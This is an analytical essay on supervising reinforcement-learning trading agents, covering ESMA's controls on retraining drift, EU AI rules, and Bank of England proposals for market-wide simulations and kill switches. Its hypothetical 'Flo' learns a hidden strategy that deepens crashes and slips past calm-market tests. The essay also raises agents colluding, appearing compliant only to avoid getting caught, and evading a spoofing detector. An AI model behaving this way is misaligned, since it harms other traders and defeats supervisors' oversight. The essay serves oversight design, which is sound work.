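The firm's own check never raises an alarm, because no version differs from the previous one by more than 2%. Live profits wouldn't reveal the problem either while the market stays calm. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, but averaged over all 1,000 states, it would notice on night 35, when the cost of a sale in a lasting thin market would already have more than doubled. Comparing only the order size in thin markets with that of the tested version would work, because the difference passes 5% on the third night.

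By ESMA's definition, the drift is material by then at the latest, because the agent's behaviour has clearly changed. The drift has not yet done any harm, and the sale would even cost slightly less on night 3, since the agent now spreads it over 13 orders instead of 12. The cost doubles only on night 29, so an alarm on night 3 would give the firm several weeks to find out why the agent is selling less.

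A limit of 5% per night still allows large changes to build up. An agent whose orders shrank by just under 5% every night would halve them in 14 nights without breaching the limit. Even at 2% per night, the order would shrink to three shares after 250 trading days, when the annual review is due.

Real retraining would be less regular, and some changes would cancel out. If each 2% change were equally likely to go up or down, the agent would typically be about 15% away from the tested version after 60 nights. It would often pass the 5% limit within a week or so, so a firm that retested each time would be testing constantly. It would be more practical to retrain every night in the test environment but release a new version only once a month, after a full test. The designated person would then authorise 12 releases a year instead of about 250, though the live policy could be up to a month out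 of date.

Monthly tests can repeat the same mistake on a longer timescale if the firm compares each release only with the one before. The firm should also compare each release with the first approved version and test it over a full hour of selling in a thin market. The hour-long test measures the cost directly and doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right percentage.

### Hard and soft blocks

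Pre-trade controls limit the damage if the firm misses such a drift. ESMA divides them into hard blocks, which RTS 6 requires, and soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends. Hard blocks must cover price, value, volume, messages and repeated executions. Traders can't override a hard block, even with another person's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving risk management and compliance. In exceptional circumstances, RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

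A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold. ESMA recommends that dismissing it take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, a single click was enough. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the monitoring staff. A learned policy can't respond to a warning the way a trader can, so for an agent that trades without human approval, a soft block is mainly useful for alerting those staff.

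ESMA says firms should limit the original order and add up the small orders it is split into, as well as check each small order sent to an exchange. This guards against an algorithm that keeps trading after its order is complete, as Knight's Power Peg did.

None of these blocks would stop the retrained agent from drifting, because its orders get smaller. At the end of the hour on night 60, it would try to sell about 4,200 shares at once. A hard block at 1,000 shares would prevent that sale and leave most of the shares unsold, so the firm would need a person or a backup schedule ready to take over.

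When discussing how to set the limits, ESMA says that some firms use reinforcement learning and other advanced AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. Firms should consider the risks of such signals when they design their controls. They should also count how often each control is triggered, and ESMA considers it good practice to measure the impact of their orders during the day and update the limits accordingly. Such updates could lower the share seller's cap when the order book becomes thin. They would also need a safeguard, because a calm market could gradually loosen the limits, just as it made the agent too patient.

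### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds few requirements for trading algorithms for now. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, including an assessment before they reach the market. ESMA says AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use, although the scope of that category is reviewed every year. Transparency duties may apply to a trading system meant to interact directly with people, but an agent that only sends orders to an exchange would not meet that condition.

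FIA and FIA EPTA (2024), which represent the futures industry and Europe's principal trading firms, told the European Commission that the current framework "is technology-neutral and should remain so". In their view, MiFID II and the EU's laws on data protection and digital resilience already provide the necessary controls, and separate AI rules for finance would overlap with them. They describe the problems of AI as ordinary technology risks that their members have years of experience managing. They say new rules should cover only risks that nobody adequately supervises yet, which they expect to be a very small area. AFME, an association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, similarly said that many AI risks "are not new".

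The argument is strong for order limits and kill switches, which work the same way for any program. A law written around today's learning methods could soon be out of date, and ESMA was able to include retraining in its definition of a material change without new legislation. The associations' response is less helpful on learned policies, since most of its examples concern tasks such as reading documents, detecting fraud and answering customers' questions. FMSB, whose members also trade in these markets, is more cautious and says some risks of AI models are well managed while others may be new.

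Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued for closer supervision in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* (2022). They object that technology-neutral rules focus on market access and visible trading behaviour. Firms largely assess their own systems, so supervisors don't know how those systems are built and can't tell which need the most attention. Exchanges also check algorithms, but they compete for the business of the firms they are supposed to police.

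The three researchers suggest adding to the existing rules in proportion to risk. They would classify trading systems by their methods, capabilities and potential harm. Checks before release and enforcement afterwards would take account of the AI life cycle, a concept adapted from software engineering that covers a system's development and use. Regulators would need enough technical knowledge to do this work or delegate it to an independent body. A frozen agent that can only sell a client's 10,000 shares might then need few extra checks. A market maker that retrains every night might have to show a supervisor its reward function before release and comparisons with the tested version afterwards. RTS 6 does not specifically require a review of the reward, although the reward was the clearest warning sign in the benchmark experiment.

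Azzutti and his colleagues acknowledge that supervisors have a limited understanding of AI, and that forcing firms to open up their systems could expose valuable trade secrets. A proposed US rule, Regulation AT, would have let supervisors inspect trading firms' source code. Because a learned policy's code reveals little, inspecting it would have put trade secrets at risk without helping supervisors much. Supervisors would learn more from test results and records of drift, which would also be less useful to a competitor.

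Their paper drew on the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which had not yet become law, and ESMA has since answered part of their criticism. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments. But firms still do the testing themselves, and the advice on retraining is not binding. In a later article, Azzutti argues that the AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems are potentially better than MiFID II's requirements for firms that use trading algorithms.

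The retraining example supports a narrower reform that the industry could accept without giving up its principle. A binding rule could require every firm to measure the cumulative change in its algorithm since the last fully tested version, under both normal and stressed conditions. This requirement would apply equally to a neural network retrained every night and a written trading rule that a programmer adjusts every week. It would not satisfy Azzutti and his colleagues, because the firm would still choose the test conditions and judge its own results.

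## The Bank of England's proposals for market-wide tests and kill switches

EU rules make each firm responsible for testing its own algorithms, but some dangers arise only when many programs trade at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. Its main worry is amplification, in which the system makes a shock bigger instead of absorbing it as a stable system would.

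In his May 2024 speech, Hall imagined two trading programs, "Val" and "Flo", to show how learned strategies might amplify shocks. He was speaking for himself, not for the FPC. He stressed that the risks came from programs firms might build in future and that he saw no such programs in the market at the time. He said trading firms were cautious about them, partly because the same problems would hurt the firms' own performance.

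### Val trades on value

Val is a neural network that estimates what an asset is worth. It trains on past prices and all readable financial data, then buys underpriced assets and sells overpriced ones, within risk limits. Its managers may fine-tune it with human feedback, in which a person repeatedly chooses the better of two responses and training adjusts the reward function to fit these choices. Hall warned that nobody would know the resulting reward function. The reward was the clearest warning sign in the benchmark experiment, but a reviewer of Val would have no reward formula to read.

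At first, Val outperforms human traders through a long calm period, investors move their money to programs like it, and people leave the market. Hall had watched this happen in one part of the market. Early in his career, traders raced to respond to economic data such as US employment figures, but no sensible person now expects to react faster than a machine.

As more money follows the same strategy, prices become more accurate but each trade earns less, so firms borrow more to keep up their returns. Suppose the return on a strategy falls from 4% a year to 1%. Ignoring interest, a fund now needs $4 of assets for every dollar of its own money to earn what it did before. If the assets then lose 10% of their value, the fund loses 40% of its money.

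Hall compared this with LTCM, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, leading the US Federal Reserve to coordinate a rescue. LTCM's risk calculations had left out earlier turbulent periods such as 1987. An RL policy trained only on calm markets has the same weakness.

Hall's other worry about Val was herding, in which many traders make the same trade at the same time. Human traders understand different parts of the market, which keeps their strategies diverse. Firms that use neural networks might converge on one best design. Hall called this an intuition and thought new models might make the market more diverse at first.

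A firm can't detect herding by testing its own program. Suppose 100 programs each sell in one hour out of ten. If they decide independently, about ten sell in a typical hour, and more than 20 do so less than once in a thousand hours. If they have all learned the same strategy, all 100 sell in the same one hour out of ten and none sell in the other nine. Each program sells equally often in both cases, so a test of one program would give the same results.

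Safety limits can also cause herding. Hall pointed to flash crashes, in which high-frequency firms with similar stop-loss practices set off self-reinforcing selling. This complicates his advice that every trading algorithm should have stop limits, because a limit that protects one firm may force it to sell into the same falling market as its rivals.

### Flo trades on other traders

Flo predicts what other traders will do. It trains in a simulated market with other learning programs, and its policy adapts to theirs. Hall mentioned the study of learned collusion by Dou and colleagues as one sign of where this could lead. He also warned that Flo may learn to make sudden changes in supply and demand larger or more likely, because it can profit from them, whereas they hurt Val. This incentive could stay hidden on normal days and produce destabilising behaviour when a shock hits.

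An invented example, not Hall's, shows how this could happen. Suppose the price falls two cents for every 1,000 shares Flo sells and rises two cents for every 1,000 it buys. Flo can sell 5,000 shares and buy them back. After bad news, other funds have stop-loss orders at $18.90, orders to sell automatically if the price falls that far. Their sales would push the price down to $18.00.

| | Normal day | After bad news |
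|---|---|---|
| Price before Flo sells | $20.00 | $19.00 |
| Flo's average selling price | $19.95 | $18.95 |
| Price when Flo starts to buy | $19.90 | $18.00 |
| Flo's average buying price | $19.95 | $18.05 |
| Flo's profit before fees | $0 | $4,500 |

On a normal day, Flo would only lose the fees on these trades, so training teaches it not to make them. After the bad news, the same trades earn $4,500, and the total fall in the price doubles from $1 to $2. A frozen policy could contain both responses. A supervisor who watched it for months in a calm market would see neither the sale nor any sign that the policy had learned it.

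Human traders have the same incentive, and Hall noted that the FCA deals with it through its rules on market abuse.

### Hall's remedies

Hall wanted firms to test trading programs in sandboxes, simulated markets where many agents trade with each other. Managers would watch the programs' output for erratic behaviour and enforce stop limits, with a kill switch as a last resort. He understood that firms were already taking a safer course, using deep learning to find trading signals and conventional, more predictable algorithms to trade on them.

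He also proposed changes to stress tests. Testers should search for the scenarios in which a program does worst, because they can't rely on a neural network to respond smoothly as conditions change. They should examine how the program reacts, as well as whether the firm would survive, and look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. They should also repeat the tests, because a program may forget what it learned or other programs may influence its learning (opponent shaping).

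Hall also suggested training programs on the regulator's rule book. He took this idea from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model learned to judge its own answers against a written "constitution" and improve them. Regulators or exchanges could require similar training for Flo. Hall was unsure whether this was necessary, since managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do, and he expected each firm to need its own version. Firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules so that the program didn't forget them, and test whether it had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

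This idea suits language models, which can read a rule book. The share-selling agent receives only four numbers, so its developers would have to turn each rule into a limit or a penalty. That is easy for a maximum position but hard for a ban on misleading signals. Byrd had to build a spoofing detector, and his agents may have found ways around it.

Flo's trades would be harder still to penalise. Each one is a real sale at the market price, and selling in a falling market is normally legal. Developers could measure the effect on the price directly by running the same simulated shock with and without the program:

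amplification = largest price fall with the program / largest price fall without it

Flo scores 2 in the example. A program that scores below 1 reduces the shock. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the score exceeds 1, without deciding which orders count as manipulation. But they would need a simulator in which other traders react, and the penalty would only teach the program to avoid amplifying shocks that the simulator contains.

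### From the speech to a simulated market

In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the news service MNI (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee called for stress tests specific to AI and criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that criticism in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was already analysing scenarios, but these cover the economic and market effects of AI investment and adoption, and don't test trading programs. The Bank was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. In a separate project, the closest to Hall's proposals, the Bank and international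 partners were developing simulations to find out when AI agents might herd and so amplify market stress.

On the same day, the Bank of England published its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), in which it reported that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, "such as generative or agentic AI", in a way that would present systemic risk. The FPC expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

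This judgement may not apply to RL. Agentic AI usually means systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, often with a language model at their core, and it is unclear whether the FPC would include an execution policy that chooses its own orders but has no language model. Breeden later said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing FMSB's account of its own members.

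In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will place portfolio managers built on language models in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow written rules. The researchers want to know how the language models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. A BIS outline also includes plans to study amplification under stress and ways to influence the agents' behaviour, and lists a proof-of-concept report among the results.

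### The Bank's statements since June

Breeden gave the speech *Agents of change* at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026. She said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Her emphasis had changed since April, when she described existing regulation as flexible and effective, but she announced no new rule.

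A human in the loop approves each action before the program takes it, which is impossible for an agent that sends orders every second. Breeden's remark does not rule out supervisors who monitor a program and can switch it off, but it means the Bank will need other protections against mistakes that happen too fast for them to stop.

She said that the simulation work "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would be similar to kill switches or circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) is more definite than what she said. She did not say who would operate such a switch or what would trigger it.

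An AI stress test was also only a possibility. In October, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Claims Journal, reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario. The story relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision. In these exercises, financial firms respond to a hypothetical shock over several rounds and learn about each other's actions between rounds. The current exercise, on private markets, is due to end in 2027.

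Such an exercise could help the Bank detect herding, because it would see many firms' responses together. But a firm with a learned policy would have to run the policy to know how the policy would respond. If its staff answered from their own judgement, the exercise would test how they expect the policy to behave.

The Bank's warnings became stronger in November. Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). According to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for more extensive testing of AI models before and after release, but he was speaking about AI tools in general.

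The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concludes that recent incidents show how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Its overall summary links this difficulty to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC also considered how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information.

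The Bank of England report also describes a more familiar kind of herding, in which hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money followed similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. When some of them cut their borrowing, they contributed to a rise in French bond yields, though the effects on other markets were limited. AI agents that all sell in a crisis may therefore be no worse than the people or written rules they replace, so simulators need to include conventional traders for comparison, as Project Logos does.

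### Finding a strategy that pays only in a crisis

A simulation can reveal Flo's strategy only if it recreates the conditions in which the strategy is profitable. For example, if none of the simulated funds has stop-loss orders, Flo's sale earns nothing, however often the tester runs the simulation.

Even if a simulation can produce every relevant condition, random testing may not produce them together. Suppose Flo amplifies a shock only when the price has recently fallen sharply, the order book is thin and stop-loss orders are close to the current price. If each condition holds in 5% of simulated hours, independently of the others, all three hold in one hour out of 8,000 on average. A test of 1,000 random hours would have a 12% chance of including such an hour. The tester would need about 24,000 hours for a 95% chance.

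Real crises tend to bring these conditions together, so a tester should simulate them together. Hall's search for the worst scenarios could also help. A program could start with an hour in which Flo sold slightly more than expected, change the conditions a little, and keep the changes that made Flo sell more. This works well if Flo's behaviour changes gradually. But if Flo sells nothing until the price comes within ten cents of the stop-loss orders and then sells 5,000 shares, the program can't tell which earlier changes to keep, because none of them affects Flo's sales.

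What Flo encountered in training also matters. A policy that learns from rewards must encounter a profitable strategy, or something similar, before it can learn to use it. If a kind of crisis was missing from both training and testing, nobody knows what a frozen policy will do in it. The policy may make the crisis worse by accident or apply something it learned from smaller shocks, but it can't have learned a strategy specifically for that crisis.

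A crisis that was in the firm's training simulator but not in the supervisor's test is more worrying, because the policy could have a well-practised strategy that the test never triggers. Supervisors could reduce this risk by asking firms for their training scenarios and including them in the test. They could also train a new agent with the firm's reward function in a market full of stop-loss orders. If the new agent learns to trigger those orders, the reward function encourages amplification, even if the firm's current policy has not learned to do the same.

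None of this is enough for a policy that keeps learning while it trades, because it could pass every test and then learn the strategy during the crisis. Freezing the policy when markets become turbulent would prevent that, but would also stop it from adapting to the new conditions.

A market-wide test also needs the other firms' policies, which are trade secrets and may change every night. Even if a regulator collected them all, the result would describe the market only on the day the firms submitted them. Simplified traders are easier to obtain and may be good enough to show that amplification is possible, but not how likely it is in the real market.

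### What carries over from language models

The Bank's simulation work in 2026 uses language models. Breeden referred to Project Logos when she described the experiments on herding, and the BIS announcement doesn't mention RL policies. Much of the setup could also work with RL agents, because the simulated market, the shocks and the measure of how often agents make the same trade don't depend on how the agents choose their actions. The BIS hopes to provide a reusable foundation for later research, which could add RL agents.

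The findings will be harder to apply to RL policies, because the two kinds of agent may herd for different reasons. Agents built on the same few language models may interpret a news story the same way. RL policies that never read the news may herd because they trained on the same price data, with similar rewards, or in the same vendor's simulator. Requiring firms to use different language models would not reduce that herding. Project Logos also studies how agents divide money among assets, while many RL policies decide how to place individual orders, where a few seconds can matter.

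Flo and Project Logos's agents differ even more in their hidden incentives. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language-model traders different strategies in a simulated market with an order book and found that the traders followed their instructions consistently. A tester can compare such an agent's behaviour with its instructions, but Flo learns its strategy from the reward, so the tester has no written strategy to check it against. A reassuring result from Project Logos would therefore be weak evidence about Flo, because the project's agents are not trained to earn profits in the market the researchers are testing.

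Breeden also worried that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals. An RL policy's behaviour can drift even if its objective stays the same, so a firm that checked only the objective would miss the change. For example, nightly retraining in calm markets taught the share seller to wait, although its reward function hadn't changed.

Her suggestion that objectives could include public policy goals may be easier to apply to RL than to language models. An RL policy already has a numerical reward, and developers can add a penalty for amplification to it. The firm would bear the cost of a penalty that benefits others, so firms probably wouldn't make it large enough unless a rule required it.

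### Who would stop the market, and on what signal?

A market-wide stop would need to be fast. Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 caused a sharp fall in European shares within five minutes, too little time for a committee to meet, find the cause and decide what to do. An exchange can pause trading automatically, but only in its own market, and traders may be able to continue elsewhere. The UK authorities could coordinate a halt across British exchanges, but trading in New York or Frankfurt would continue unless foreign authorities joined in.

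A simple signal, such as a 10% fall in an index, would let a kill switch act quickly. But a fall in prices doesn't show what caused it, and Breeden was describing a stop for a meltdown caused by faulty AI. Prices could fall as far after the outbreak of a war, when sellers would be responding sensibly to bad news. A halt to all trading, whatever the cause, would avoid the need to distinguish the two cases, but it would be an ordinary circuit breaker with little to do with AI.

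A more selective switch would stop only learned programs. EU rules already require firms to know which algorithm is responsible for each order, and regulators could also require firms to record which algorithms are learned. The authorities would then need to know what these programs were buying as well as what they were selling. Suppose traders want to sell 100,000 shares and buy 80,000 at current prices, and learned programs account for 70% of the selling. The table shows how much buying and selling would remain if the authorities stopped these programs and everyone else carried on as before.

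| Learned programs' share of buying | Left to sell | Left to buy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000 | 32,000 | 2,000 more to buy |
| 90% | 30,000 | 8,000 | 22,000 more to sell |

Before the stop, the excess of selling was 20,000 shares. Stopping the learned programs removes this excess in one case but increases it in the other, where many of the programs were market makers still buying from everyone else. A switch based only on who was selling would operate the same way in both cases. The authorities could instead stop learned programs from selling but let them keep buying. That would block sales that firms need to make for good reasons, including the sale of the share-selling agent's 6,000 shares.

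Traders may also sell faster if they expect a halt. Suppose a fund has to sell today. Selling at once would cost it $2,000 in market impact. Selling slowly would cost $500 if trading continues, but if a halt comes first, the fund will be stuck with its shares and expects to lose $5,000. Let h be the chance that a halt comes first. Selling at once is cheaper if:

2,000 < 500 × (1 − h) + 5,000 × h, so h > 1/3

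When the chance of a halt is 20%, the fund sells slowly. If other sellers push the price closer to the threshold and the chance rises to 40%, the fund sells everything at once, which pushes the price even closer. The rule meant to stop a crash could therefore speed it up just before the halt.

If buyers instead used the pause to study the news and then came back, the fund might expect to lose only $1,500 after a halt. Waiting would then always cost less than selling at once, so the fund would have no reason to rush. Whether anticipation of a halt speeds up selling therefore depends heavily on what traders expect when the market reopens. The authorities could keep the threshold secret to make the rush harder to time, but firms could not then train and test their programs for it.

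A language-model agent that reads the news could take a new halt rule into account on the day the authorities announce it. A frozen RL policy would not do so unless its training had included similar halts, so it might keep selling slowly until trading stopped. Its developers could add halts to the simulator, but a program like Flo could then learn to exploit them. Funds rushing to sell before a halt are as predictable as funds with stop-loss orders, and Flo could profit by pushing the price close enough to the threshold to start the rush.

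After a halt, someone also has to decide which programs may trade again. A halt doesn't change a frozen policy's weights, so if the policy helped cause the crash, it may start selling again as soon as the market reopens. The reopening prices may also be far from anything in its training data. The authorities could at first allow learned programs only to reduce their positions, and require a new test before they resume normal trading. Firms would need to prepare that test before the halt, because building one during a crisis would keep their market makers out when other traders most need them.
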